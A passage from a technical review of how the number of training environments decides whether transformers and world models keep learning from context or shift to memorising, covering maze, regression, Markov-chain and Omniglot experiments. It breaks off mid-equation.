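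The 128-maze model does more than recognise stored mazes, though. In unseen mazes it gains 4 dB over the first 1,000 frames, and recalling a stored maze with a different layout is unlikely to explain all of that gain. The model may also be picking up the camera's height and field of view, or the textures on the walls. After 1,000 frames it stops improving in unseen mazes but still improves slightly in seen ones.

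The Dreamer rows fit the idea of recognition more closely. In unseen mazes, Dreamer's predictions get worse after the first ten frames, as one would expect from a model that grows more confident in the wrong maze. When trained on 32,000 mazes, it reached about 22 dB on both seen and unseen ones. Wang and colleagues use Dreamer mainly to show that its architecture makes poor use of long contexts, but its results also show that the effect of training on few environments isn't limited to L2World.

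Training on long walks also helped. When the same number of frames was cut into sequences of 100, the model trained on 32,000 mazes reached only 20.31 dB on unseen mazes, more than 4 dB less than with long walks.

These results don't measure over-training directly, because all the L2World models were trained for ten passes through their data and are compared by number of mazes. The comparison also can't separate the effect of having few mazes from the effect of repeating each one many times, because the 128-maze model was trained on each maze 250 times as often. Checkpoints from different points in that model's training would have helped with both problems, but the published tables include only finished models.

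### Transfer to houses and shuffled contexts

Wang and colleagues then trained the maze models further on ProcTHOR, a simulator of furnished houses, and tested them in unseen houses. With the smaller ProcTHOR training set, the model first trained on 32,000 mazes reached 22.04 dB at 10,000 frames, while the model first trained on 128 mazes reached 16.46 dB.

The 5.6 dB gap overstates the usual advantage. At 1,000 frames the advantage was less than 1 dB (21.89 against 20.94), and at the first frame the 128-maze model was ahead by 2.7 dB. The gap is so large because the 128-maze model collapsed somewhere beyond 1,000 frames. The ProcTHOR walks are only 2,000 frames long, so a 10,000-frame context is much longer than anything in the later training. The number of houses the models trained on is also unclear. A table lists 5,000 and 40,000 environments for the two ProcTHOR sets, while the appendix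 mentions 336 training houses.

With the larger ProcTHOR set, the model trained on 32,000 mazes improved overall, but its PSNR now fell from 25.40 dB at 1,000 frames to 23.94 dB at 10,000. With the smaller set, its PSNR had risen slightly over that range. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on short walks damaged the model's ability to use very long contexts. If so, further training also reduced in-context ability here, but because the sequences were short.

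Another test shuffled 20% or 50% of the observations in the context and left the actions in place. Performance fell more for the 32,000-maze model than for the 128-maze model, which fits the idea that the former relies more on the context. Recognizing a familiar maze would still work well after shuffling, because a few views can identify it in any order. But to map a new maze, a model has to match each movement with the view it led to.

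### Other work on adapting world models

No other group seems to have repeated the cart-pole checkpoint comparison, but several later papers report related results. *Graph In-Context Operator Networks for Generalizable Spatiotemporal Prediction* (2026) gives training curves for models of air pollution. Models that learned a single operator (a rule for turning past measurements into a forecast) got worse on validation data as training went on, while an in-context model trained on many operators hardly got worse. However, the validation data may come from the same operators, in which case this could be ordinary overfitting. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) describes control policies trained on three fixed settings, whose performance in unfamiliar settings peaked early in training and then declined.

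A world model can also fail in a new place without mistaking it for another environment. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained world models in one room of a four-room grid and tested them in the other rooms without letting them adapt. When the input was the agent's position on the whole map, errors grew in the new rooms, especially far outside the range of the training positions. When the input was the distance to nearby obstacles, predictions stayed much more accurate. Some of the gap between seen and unseen environments can therefore come from how the inputs represent the world. This can't fully explain the cart-pole results, since the early and final checkpoints receive the same inputs.

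*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) compares in-context learning with methods that continue training at test time and methods in which a second network generates weight changes. Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use such a second network and report that, with a few seconds of new data, it gives better results than in-context learning. They pretrained it on a variety of environments, so their method also depends on diverse training data.

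### Late training in *Scaling to Adapt*

In the closest thing to a replication, *Scaling to Adapt* (November 2026), Yan, Dong and colleagues trained world models on images of a small grid where hidden rules change what a command does. One rule turns every movement by 90 degrees, and another adds a wind that blows the agent south. They trained the models on nine single rules across thousands of grid layouts, then tested them on ten pairs of rules that had not appeared together in training. The context was a set of up to 256 transitions, each with an image, an action and the image that followed.

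The models learned from this context. On unseen pairs, they predicted the agent's next position correctly in 31.6% of cases without context and in 69.3% with 256 transitions. Context from a different layout with the same rules helped just as much, while context from the wrong rules made accuracy lower than with no context. When the experimenters paired each action with the outcome of a different action, most or all of the benefit disappeared.

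Yan, Dong and colleagues also tracked prediction error during six training runs with models of different sizes. They compared the third and last quarters of each run, using 256 transitions of context. Error on new layouts with familiar rules fell in all six runs, by 7% to 31%. Error on unseen pairs rose by 3% to 22% in five runs and fell by 2% in the smallest model.

This is stronger evidence about timing than a single early checkpoint, because it covers many checkpoints and several model sizes. But the comparison used only one random start per size, and the unseen environments were new combinations of familiar rules rather than new physics. The error is also a distance between internal codes for images, which keep changing as the model trains. That change alone is unlikely to explain the result, since the error on familiar rules fell with the same codes.

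The decline was also partial. In a separate comparison of models trained with different amounts of computation, accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near its peak of about 70% even where prediction error had started to rise. With the most computation, context still added 34.5 percentage points to accuracy, close to the best value of 34.9. The benefit of context for reaching a goal fell more clearly, from 45.9 points at the peak to 26.6. Those models differ in size as well as in training, so the drop can't be attributed to training time alone.

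One failure in the same paper looks a lot like recognition. The experimenters withheld a rule that blocks sideways movement in every second row, then tested models on it. With 256 transitions of context, overall accuracy rose from 66.8% to 87.3%, but accuracy on the moves the rule should have blocked fell from 52.6% to 0.4%, because the models usually predicted that the agent would pass through. They may have matched the context to a familiar rule that fitted most of the transitions, though the paper doesn't test that explanation.

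## How the number of environments decides what longer training does

Whether longer training makes a model worse on unseen environments depends on how many environments it trains on. In experiments that vary this number, a model trained on few environments memorises them without ever inferring new ones well. With an intermediate number, it infers new environments first and memorises later. With many, it keeps inferring new environments even in the longest runs tried. Wurgaft and colleagues found that adding environments moved the finished model from memorising to generalising in every setting they tested. The number of environments at which this happens ranges from about a hundred in one experiment to tens of thousands in another.

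### Regression: the same extra data, opposite effects

The idea of a threshold comes from regression experiments that Raventós and colleagues published in June 2023. The experiments used eight-number vectors and up to 16 pairs per sequence. The base model was an eight-layer transformer, and a small model had four layers of half the width.

With up to about 64 training vectors, the finished base model's error closely matched that of dMMSE, the memorising predictor. With more vectors, the model moved gradually towards ridge regression, the generalising predictor. This gradual change had no obvious boundary, so the experimenters tested the effect of giving a model more data from the same vectors. They kept training at 500,000 steps and raised the number of sequences per step from 256 to 512 and then 1,024.

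The extra data moved the model's predictions away from ridge with up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) vectors, but closer to ridge with 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more. The move toward ridge occurred even on the training vectors, where dMMSE has the lower error. Raventós and colleagues call the crossover the task diversity threshold. Too little exposure to each vector can't alone explain the results above the threshold, because each vector supplied about 15,600 sequences in the largest run with 32,768 vectors.

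The outcome depended on how many sequences the model saw from each vector. Doubling the number of steps gave the same threshold as doubling the number of sequences per step. Runs with equal total data also ended up alike, whether they used many small steps or fewer large ones.

Another test used new vectors that lay between two training vectors. On vectors halfway between the two, a model trained on 32 vectors did no better than dMMSE. One trained on 1,024 beat dMMSE but fell short of ridge, and one trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge.

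### When the turn comes, and when it doesn't

To study timing, Raventós and colleagues used the small model, whose threshold is near 2¹¹·⁵, or about 2,900 vectors. Up to 2¹⁰ (1,024) vectors, t\*, the step closest to ridge, followed a simple rule, with M as the number of vectors:

t\* ∝ M^0.47

With four times as many vectors, the turning point therefore came slightly less than twice as late. Adding environments delays the harm, but in this range the delay grows more slowly than the number of environments.

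The rule broke down above 1,024 vectors, where the distance to ridge kept falling until the end of training, even in runs of two million steps. Under the rule, t\* at 2,900 vectors would have come only about 1.6 times as late as at 1,024. The learning curves above the threshold also closely resembled those of a model that received a new vector with every sequence.

The weights showed a similar pattern. Raventós and colleagues averaged the weights of a model trained on a limited set of vectors with those of a model trained on unlimited vectors. Averaging the weights of two networks that have learned unrelated solutions usually produces a model that performs badly. When the limited set had about 8,000 vectors or more, the averaged model performed almost as well as the two originals, but with fewer vectors it did much worse. So the models trained on many vectors had probably learned nearly the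 same solution as the model trained on unlimited vectors.

These results make it unlikely that the models above the threshold were merely undertrained, but they don't rule it out. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, fell to zero by the end of every run. A model changes little when its learning rate is nearly zero, so the last part of a run is weak evidence about what further training at the full learning rate would do. Raventós and colleagues mention this schedule and the finite length of their runs as caveats.

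### Dimension, weight decay and model size

The threshold rose with the dimension of the vectors, from roughly 2¹⁴ at eight dimensions to 2¹⁵ at 16 and 2¹⁶ at 32. That increase is modest compared with the growth in the number of vectors needed to cover the space of possible vectors, which is exponential in the dimension. With 2²⁰ (about a million) training vectors, the transformer stayed close to ridge at every dimension tested, while dMMSE did increasingly worse by comparison. For this comparison, Raventós and colleagues used a larger model and doubled the context whenever they doubled the dimension.

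Weight decay pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. Making it stronger let models generalise from fewer vectors, but also made their predictions worse overall.

Making the small model wider or deeper raised its threshold, so the larger model needed more environments before extra training stopped pushing it towards memorising. The base model's layers contain eight times as many weights as the small model's, and its threshold is also about eight times as high. A limit on how many vectors a network can store could explain this pattern, but it can't be the whole explanation, because widening the base model further left its threshold unchanged.

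### Four phases in Markov chains

Regression experiments show when longer training stops moving a model towards memorising. Gibson and colleagues (April 2026) also found a minimum number of environments, below which the model never learns to infer new ones properly. In their main experiments, they trained two-layer transformers on between eight and 1,024 ten-state Markov chains for up to a million steps.

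At nearly every point in training, the model's predictions resembled those of one of the four predictors described earlier: the memorising one, the generalising one, or a simpler version of either that ignores the order of states. Gibson and colleagues call each stretch of training in which the model follows one of these predictors a "phase".

Every model soon entered the cruder generalising phase. It predicted each state according to how often that state had occurred so far, whatever the current state was. What came next depended on the number of chains:

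| Number of training chains | After the crude generalising phase |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 (K₁\*) | The model recognises stored chains, first by their state frequencies and gradually by their transitions |
| From about 94 to about 7,000 (K₂\*) | The model abruptly starts counting transitions, which works for any chain, and later memorises |
| Above about 7,000 | The model counts transitions and, by extrapolation, never memorises |

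The 128-chain run described earlier, in which error on unseen chains fell and then climbed, lies just inside the middle range.

The first row matters when comparing an early checkpoint with a late one. For chains drawn as in this experiment, guessing uniformly over the ten states gives an average loss 0.37 higher than predicting from the true transition probabilities, while predicting from an unrelated chain's table gives a loss 0.90 higher. Choosing the closest of a few stored chains reduces the 0.90 only a little, and predicting from state frequencies is slightly better than guessing uniformly. An early checkpoint that uses only the crude rule can therefore beat a late checkpoint that has memorised, even though it never learned how the new chain behaves. The early model of four cart-poles may have had a similar advantage, since it could have learned how cart-poles behave in general without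 being able to estimate the physics of a new one.

A model that has memorised its training environments can do worse on new ones than a uniform guess. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, trained small transformers on sequences drawn from a fixed set of urns, each with its own proportions of 64 symbols. After training on 32 urns, a model was close to optimal on those urns, but its loss on new urns was higher than if it had given all 64 symbols equal probability.

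### How the induction head counts transitions

To find the connections that each phase depends on, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average over many sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. The connections that mattered formed a small circuit for each phase.

The circuit that counts transitions is an induction head, a mechanism that researchers had already found in large language models. Suppose the sequence so far contains "3, 7" twice and "3, 2" once, and the current state is 3. The circuit works as follows:

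1. In the first layer, each position attends to the position just before it and copies that state. The two positions that hold a 7 after a 3 now also carry the information "preceded by 3", and so does the position that holds the 2.
2. In the second layer, the current position, which holds a 3, attends to the positions marked "preceded by 3".
3. The circuit averages the states at those positions. It finds 7 in two cases out of three and 2 in one, and the network turns these frequencies into a prediction.

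Nothing in these steps depends on which chain produced the sequence, so the circuit works equally well on seen and unseen chains.

### How the recognition circuit finds a stored chain

The circuit for recognising chains by their transitions also begins by looking at the previous state, but then it does something different:

1. **Encode.** The first layer's feedforward block, the part of a layer that processes each position separately, turns each pair of neighbouring states, such as "3, 7", into a list of numbers.
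2. **Pool.** The second attention layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence and averages these lists. Gibson and colleagues call the result a task vector.
3. **Decode.** The second feedforward block combines the task vector with the current state and produces the next-state probabilities of the matching stored chain.

The encoding has to be nonlinear. If the network added a code for the first state of each pair to a code for the second, the average would show how often each state occurred but not which state followed which.

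To test this account, Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence produced by chain B and inserted it into the model while it was processing a sequence from chain A. The model then predicted the next state using B's transition table. They also trained simple decoders on the task vectors. The results suggested that the vectors encode which stored chain is likely, rather than the sequence's transition frequencies.

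### A race between two circuits

Outcomes varied widely among models trained on close to 94 chains. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models, each from a different random start, on the same 94 chains. Some formed an induction head quickly, and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race between the memorising circuit and the induction head, which both contribute to the same prediction. Training gives more weight to whichever currently predicts better, and that circuit then receives more of the updates that improve it. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would eventually have predicted better. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer with more chains, so memorising wins only when there are few. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential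 learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, had already argued that the threshold depends on relative learning speeds rather than on how much the network can store.

If this is right, a change in the speed of either circuit should move the threshold. Gibson and colleagues tried both:

- **Slowing the induction head.** They cut the updates that teach the first layer to attend to the previous state to a tenth of their normal size, and lengthened training to compensate. The threshold roughly doubled.
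- **Speeding up memorising.** They told the model which chain had produced each training sequence. The threshold rose about tenfold.

In both cases, memorising won out at numbers of chains where it normally would not have. In separate checks, each change mainly affected its intended circuit.

Slowing the induction head was the cleaner test because it left the network's size and structure unchanged, so a difference in storage can't explain the result. Telling the model which chain it is seeing speeds up memorising, but it also makes memory a better basis for prediction, because the model no longer has to identify the chain from the context. This second effect may account for some of the tenfold rise.

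### Where memorising may stop altogether

A model that wins this race with an induction head may still memorise later, because memorising gives a lower training loss. Gibson and colleagues measured how long this took. They started the clock when the induction head appeared and stopped it when the training loss fell below the best value that counting transitions can achieve, which is possible only with some memorising. With K as the number of chains, the time grew roughly as

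1 / (K₂\* − K)²

with K₂\* near 7,000. On this curve, halving the remaining distance to 7,000 makes the generalising period four times as long, and at 7,000 it becomes infinite.

The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, because no finite run can show that a model will never memorise. A second estimate supports it. Beyond about 256 chains, the models memorised only some of their training chains, and the share fell steadily as the number of chains grew. A straight line through that decline reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. The partial memorising also means that a model can switch to memory for some of its training chains while it still counts transitions for the rest.

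Gibson and colleagues suspect that limited capacity causes this upper boundary. They built a simplified model with only the recognition circuit and changed its parts one at a time. Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers lowered the boundary about tenfold, while adding a layer to the encoder made almost no difference. Longer task vectors raised the boundary steeply, at least up to 100 numbers, the size of a full ten-by-ten transition table. So producing the right table once the chain is known seems harder than identifying the chain.

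The two boundaries have different causes. Speed determines whether the model ever learns to infer new chains, and capacity probably determines whether it eventually goes back to memorising. This would also explain why earlier studies disagreed about which one matters.

### Why no threshold is a universal number

The published thresholds come from different tests as well as different problems:

| Experiment | What the test asks | Threshold |
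|---|---|---|
| Regression, base model | Does more data move the model towards ridge? | 16,384 to 32,768 vectors |
| Regression, small model | Same | About 2,900 vectors |
| Markov chains, K₁\* | Does an induction head form within 10,000 steps? | About 94 chains |
| Markov chains, K₂\* | At what number would the time to memorise become infinite? | About 7,000 chains |

Two tests can disagree about whether the same model is above the threshold. With 2,048 vectors, the small regression model moved closer to ridge throughout a single run, which suggests that it was above the threshold. But runs with more data ended further from ridge, which puts it below.

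Some cut-offs are also partly a matter of choice. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) measures how far test loss exceeds training loss, relative to training loss, and uses a ratio of five as a rough boundary between memorising and generalising. A ratio of three or ten would have put the boundary at a different number of environments.

The architecture and the data matter too. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compared two simplified attention models on the same nonlinear tasks. One applied a fixed transformation to the inputs, and the other learned a transformation after the attention step. The learned version usually needed less training data to reach a low error, but the fixed version could do better on tasks seen in training when there were few tasks and plenty of data. Which model did better also depended on the context lengths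 used in training and testing.

Therefore, 100 mazes may not be enough even though 94 Markov chains were, and a language model may not need 30,000 kinds of task.

### Slow memorising can look like none

A threshold can also depend on the length of training. Suppose the time a model needs to memorise its environments grows in proportion to their number. In a run of fixed length, models trained on few environments will memorise them and models trained on many will not, so the results will show a threshold number of environments. That number would be ten times higher if the run were ten times as long.

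The theory of Cagnetta and Christensen predicts this kind of behaviour for urns. With M urns, V symbols and n training symbols in total, even the best possible learner has an average loss above that of the memorising predictor by about

M(V − 1) / 2n.

To memorise M urns with V different symbols, the learner has to learn M(V − 1) independent proportions, so memorising sets in once the number of symbols seen in training clearly exceeds M(V − 1). The theory treats the counting rule for new urns as a table with V² entries, so the amount of data needed to learn it doesn't depend on the number of urns. With 8,192 urns and 64 different symbols, memorising involves about 516,000 unknowns and the counting rule about 4,100.

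The period in which a model generalises should then grow in proportion to the number of urns, but always end eventually. Small transformers closely matched this prediction. Their error on new urns fell after about the same amount of data regardless of the number of urns, and rose again once the training symbols outnumbered the unknowns. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a model will inevitably lose in-context learning as its training data grow, unless something limits its size or training.

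For example, with 32 distinct symbols and a million training symbols, by this theory the amount of data matches the number of unknowns at about 32,000 urns. An experimenter who tried 3,000 urns and 300,000 urns would see memorising in the first case and generalising in the second, and might report a threshold in between. With ten million training symbols, data and unknowns would match at about 320,000 urns.

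The regression threshold, by contrast, stayed at about 2,900 vectors when Raventós and colleagues gave the small model up to eight times as much data. If it had risen in proportion to the data, it would have reached about 23,000. At least in that range, the threshold did not simply depend on the length of the run.

One likely reason for the difference is network size. Raventós and colleagues kept the network fixed as they added vectors, so it may eventually have been too small to store them all. Cagnetta and Christensen searched for the best network size and training settings in each case. They also varied the amount of training data rather than following single runs through time, and they leave open what happens over the course of training.

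Under either account, if a model trained on a fixed number of environments hasn't got worse on unseen ones by the end of a run, it still might in a run ten times as long. A series of longer runs gives better evidence of whether it will, especially if the learning rate stays high enough for the model to keep changing.

### Which kind of diversity counts

So far, diversity has meant the number of environments. Researchers also use the word for the number of types of task, such as linear and quadratic regression, as Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*. They propose a third measure, based on the directions in which the training vectors vary.

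Suppose each regression vector has four components. In one group of training vectors, only the first and second components are nonzero. In another group, only the first and third are. The groups share the first direction, and each adds one of its own. Diversity in this sense is the number of directions the groups do not share.

Kwon and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer trained on both groups can handle any combination of the directions it has seen. For example, it could predict well for the vector (1, 1, 1, 0), which belongs to neither group. But it could not handle a vector with a large fourth component, even if it trained on more vectors from the same two groups, because none of them vary in that direction.

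This agrees with the cart-pole experiment, where a wide range of physics made up for having far fewer cart-poles. It also shows why some "unseen" environments are much harder than others. A cart-pole that combines familiar gravity and pole length in a new way is an easier test than one with gravity outside the training range.

Diversity of this kind also sped up learning. Models often make almost no progress for a long time before the loss suddenly drops. This plateau was shorter when the training vectors came from two overlapping groups than when they came from a single group covering the same directions. The analysis suggests that the model spends most of the plateau learning the directions the groups share, then learns the others quickly.

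The proof can't show whether longer training would undo this generalisation, because it assumes an unlimited supply of vectors from each group and a simplified attention that can't represent the memorising solution. Turnbull and Simon tested the effect of longer training with full transformers and only 256 regression vectors. Models trained on ordinary random vectors generalised at first and then memorised. Models trained on vectors chosen to match the broad distribution's overall statistics more closely kept generalising to the end of training.

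## Image-label experiments: use of context fades even where it suffices

In the regression and Markov-chain experiments, memorising the training environments gives a model a lower training loss than inferring from context. Memorising has much less of an advantage in the image-label experiments, because the model can answer every training question correctly from the context. With enough training, it still shifts to relying on its weights.

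The handwritten characters described earlier come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters, each drawn by 20 people. Each sequence has eight labelled images followed by a query, which is the image to label. A character's label never changes during training. In the sequences that matter most here, three of the eight labelled images show the query's character. Three others show a second character, so that the model can't just give the most common label, and the remaining two show other characters. Chan and colleagues call such sequences "bursty", because rare words similarly tend to appear several times in one text and then not again for a long time.

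If the query's character always has the label 23, the model can find a matching image in the context and copy its label, or it can output 23 from memory. Both methods give the same answer, so training accuracy doesn't show which one the model uses.

Two tests separate in-context learning from in-weights learning. The test of in-context learning randomly assigns the labels 0 and 1 to two characters in each sequence. The context has four images of each character, and only 0 and 1 count as answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In the test of in-weights learning, every character keeps its training label, but the query's character doesn't appear in the context, so the model can't copy the label from there. With 1,600 characters, a guess is right once in 1,600 times.

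### Which data favour copying

Chan and colleagues wanted to know why language models learn from examples in a prompt without being trained specifically to do so. They suspected that the statistics of language were responsible, so they varied the statistics of their image sequences.

A larger share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 with rotated and mirrored copies, had the same effect. The model sees each character less often when there are more of them, but this explains only part of the effect, because the model trained on 1,600 characters was much slower to store the labels even at the same number of exposures per character. Variety among the drawings of each character also favoured in-context learning, which the experimenters hadn't expected. Using twenty different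 drawings of a character makes it harder to match the query with an image in the context, but it makes storing the label harder still.

Architecture also affected whether models learned from context. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory, never beat chance on the in-context test, even with the same depth as the transformers and a similar number of parameters.

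These runs ended after 500,000 steps. In-context learning had begun to fade in some of them, but those runs included sequences whose context lacked the query's character. The model couldn't copy the label from the context in such sequences, so it had to memorize labels anyway. When every sequence was bursty, in-context learning showed no sign of fading by the end.

### A hundred times as many steps

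In 2023, Singh and colleagues repeated one of the most favourable setups, with 1,600 characters, 20 images of each and only bursty sequences. They trained 12-layer transformers for up to 50 million steps. Accuracy on the in-context test peaked after the point where Chan and colleagues had stopped training, then gradually fell, while accuracy on the in-weights test slowly rose. The model already labelled the training queries correctly, but the training loss kept falling because it also rewards confidence in the right answer.

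A full run had 1.6 billion sequences out of more than 10²⁷ possible ones, so sequences almost never repeated. But there were only 32,000 images, and each appeared about 450,000 times.

A falling in-context score could partly mean that the old labels become harder to override, because in the examples that Singh and colleagues give of this test, the characters come from the training set and only their labels are new. Counting only 0 and 1 as answers reduces this problem, because a model that favours an old label such as 23 still has to choose between 0 and 1. Chan and colleagues instead used characters the model had never seen. They also found that scores on familiar characters were only slightly higher than on new ones, though their runs were much shorter.

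Singh and colleagues then varied the model and the data:

| Change | Peak of in-context learning | Decline after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect | About as fast |
| Wider layers | Higher | Slower |
| More characters | Higher | Slower |
| 20 images per character instead of 10 | Higher | Faster |
| Moderately unequal frequencies | Much later | Slower |
| Very unequal frequencies | None | None |
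| Word pieces instead of images | Lower and earlier | Faster |

Adding characters helped more than adding images per character. With the total fixed at 256,000 images, a model trained on 12,800 characters with 20 images each had a higher peak and a slower decline than one trained on 1,600 characters with 160 images each. The second model also did worse than one trained on 1,600 characters with only 20 images each, so adding images per character helps only up to a point.

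The unequal frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the frequency of the character at rank r is proportional to 1/r^α. With α = 1, roughly the value for words in many languages, the tenth most common character appears a tenth as often as the most common one. This skew delayed the peak and slowed the decline. With α = 2, the tenth character appears a hundredth as often, and a few characters make up most of the data. The model stored their labels and never learned to copy.

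Singh and colleagues built the word-piece datasets from the lists of numbers that represent vocabulary in the LLaMA language models, grouping similar ones into 3,200 classes of five. One class contains "Britain", "England", "Madrid", "Spanish" and "Espagne". In-context learning faded on all eight datasets, although one random start never produced any. The sequences were still lists of items and labels, so the result is only weak evidence about training on actual text.

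### Signs that memory and copying compete

Singh and colleagues suspected that copying and remembering compete for space in the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Wider models have a larger residual stream, which would explain why they lost in-context learning more slowly. But width might also make copying easier. To check, the team trained some models on data that only copying could solve and others on data that only memory could solve. Width consistently helped memory but not copying, so wider models probably lose in-context learning more slowly because copying and remembering interfere less with each other.

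They also applied weight decay to one part of the network at a time. In-context learning still faded when they applied it only to the attention layers, but it faded less when they applied it only to the feedforward blocks or only to the image encoder. Earlier research had found that feedforward blocks hold most of the stored information, so making storage harder seems to help preserve copying from context. Weight decay on the whole network could stop the decline throughout the runs.

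These results suggest that stored labels displace copying from context, but they don't show how. To find out, researchers needed a model small enough to analyze piece by piece.

### The final model still needs the context

In 2025, Singh and colleagues reproduced the decline in a transformer with two attention layers and no feedforward blocks. Each sequence had two labelled images before the query, one of which always showed the same character as the query. The training set had 12,800 characters with 20 images each.

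They used four tests. Suppose that in training, character X always has the label 23 and character Y always has 24. Each test asks for the label of X:

| Test | What the context shows | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | X labelled 0, Y labelled 1, or the reverse | A correct answer requires the pairing in the context |
| In-weights | Neither X nor the label 23 | A correct answer requires memory alone |
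| Label only | The label 23, but next to another character | A correct answer requires memory, and the label's presence may help |
| Swapped | X labelled 24, Y labelled 23 | 24 comes from the context, 23 from memory |

Early in training, the model mostly answered 24 on the swapped test. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it used both context and memory, but relied increasingly on memory. By the end, it nearly always answered 23.

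However, this was the mixture of weights and context mentioned earlier, not memory alone. On the label-only test, the final model chose the correct label from the two in the context 98.7% of the time. On the in-weights test, it was right only 0.08% of the time, even in a run 16 times as long. Guessing among all 12,800 labels would be right 0.008% of the time. The model used the context to narrow down the possible answers and its weights to choose between them. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning, and it resembles environment recognition.

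In a related experiment, Singh and colleagues added feedforward blocks and trained on only five images per character. In-context learning faded and later came back, which makes it harder to say what any such model does in the end.

### One second layer with two uses

Both methods finish in the same way. In the second layer, the query looks for a label position whose content matches it, and the layer copies that label to the output. The methods differ in what the first layer puts at the label positions:

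- **While the model copies from the context,** the two layers form the induction head described earlier: each label position attends to the image just before it, and the query finds the label next to a matching image.
- **After the change,** each label position attends to itself. Singh and colleagues believe that the first layer now turns the label into a stored prototype of its character. The query then finds the label it had in training, whichever image stands next to it.

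To test this account, Singh and colleagues combined weights from different checkpoints of the same run. Earlier checkpoints given the final second layer behaved much as they had before, except at the very start of training, so the second layer hardly changed during the shift. The first layer did change, since later checkpoints given an earlier first layer "act like the earlier point", according to the team's conference slides.

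Restoring the old first layer therefore made a model that had stopped using the pairings in the context use them again. Long training had left the mechanism for matching and copying intact and changed only the information that reaches it.

### How storing labels helps copying to form

The shared layer also helps explain why models learn to copy even though training later replaces copying. Singh and colleagues trained a model on sequences with freshly shuffled labels, where only copying works, and it made almost no progress for a long time. It learned to copy quickly when trained on ordinary data, where it could also memorize labels.

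A likely reason is that copying needs two attention layers to work together. Attaching images to labels in the first layer helps only once the second layer uses those pairings, which it can't do until they exist. Storing labels takes only one attention layer, so training can develop the second layer for that first. After that, only the first layer has to change for copying to work.

In line with this, the model trained on shuffled labels learned quickly when the experimenters gave it a finished second layer from an ordinary run. Because that layer could have been shaped by an earlier copying phase, they also tried second layers from a run on label-only sequences, where copying never helps. These worked too, but only when taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into the run. Layers taken earlier were too unformed, and those taken later were probably too specialised.

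The help depends on storage being slow. A model that had fully learned the label-only task never learned to copy when it was moved to ordinary data. Storage doesn't require the model to learn copying first, since a model whose first layer couldn't attend to the previous image stored the labels at about the usual pace.

Once both methods exist, they pull the first layer in different directions, because a label position that gives its attention to itself has less left for the image before it. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "strategy coopetition", and they reduce it to an equation. Training adjusts four vectors, **a**, **b**, **c** and **d**, towards target values marked with an asterisk, to minimise

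L = (‖**a**\*⊗**b**\*⊗**c**\* − **a**⊗**b**⊗**c**‖² + μ) × ‖**d**\*⊗**b**\*⊗**c**\* − **d**⊗**b**⊗**c**‖² + α‖**a**⊗**d**‖²

The symbol ⊗ means that every component of one vector multiplies every component of the others. The first bracket is the error of copying, and the next factor is the error of the stored-label method. These errors are multiplied together, so success at either method lowers the loss. Both methods use **b** and **c**, which stand for the second layer, but copying also needs **a** and the stored-label method also needs **d**. The last term penalises having **a** and **d** at the same time.

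μ is an error that copying cannot remove. If the model learns **a** and leaves **d** at zero, a loss proportional to μ remains. If it instead learns **d** and returns **a** to zero, the loss falls to zero. In the simulations, **d** takes longer to learn because it has 160 components and **a** has 20. The error of copying therefore drops first, then rises again as **d** replaces **a**.

Singh and colleagues built a shared part, a conflict and a slight final advantage into the equation, so it shows that these are enough to produce the rise and fall, but not that they cause it in the real network. Better support comes from a prediction: if the final advantage, μ, is zero, the faster method should win and stay. In the real task, μ could come from the drawings, because copying has to match the query with a different person's drawing of the same character, while a stored prototype stays the same.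 Singh and colleagues therefore made the matching image in the context identical to the query. Copying then persisted in the small model and showed no sign of decline in the 12-layer one.

### A race between independent circuits

Nguyen and Reddy studied a case with no shared layer. Their items are random vectors, each with a fixed label of +1 or −1. The context contains N = 100 labelled items, and the query is an exact copy of one of them. The model has one attention layer followed by a feedforward network.

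When the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 items, the model memorised the labels and never learned to copy them from the context. When it had far more, the model learned to copy and had memorised almost nothing by the end of the run. The same kind of feedforward network, trained alone, could memorise every set that Nguyen and Reddy tried, up to 50,000 items, so a lack of storage does not seem to explain why the model memorised so little.

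They explain the threshold with a simplified model in which attention and the feedforward network each produce a score for the label, and the prediction depends on their sum. Two numbers describe the attention part: β is how sharply it picks out the matching item, and w is how much weight the copied label gets. The matching item receives the share

e^β / (e^β + N − 1)

of the attention. With 100 items, that is 1% at β = 0, 60% at β = 5 and more than 99% at β = 10.

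Early in training, the two numbers grow according to

dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β

Here c₁ is the average probability that the feedforward network gives to the wrong label, and c₂ is a number between 0 and 1 that also depends on the network's progress. Increases in w and β speed up each other's growth, so copying develops slowly at first and then abruptly.

Both speeds contain c₁, which starts at one half and shrinks as the feedforward network memorises labels. Attention learns from the remaining errors, so each memorised label slows its learning, and the two parts compete even though they share no weights.

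If the feedforward network memorised nothing, copying would appear after a time of about

t = N√(2π) e^(−β₀)

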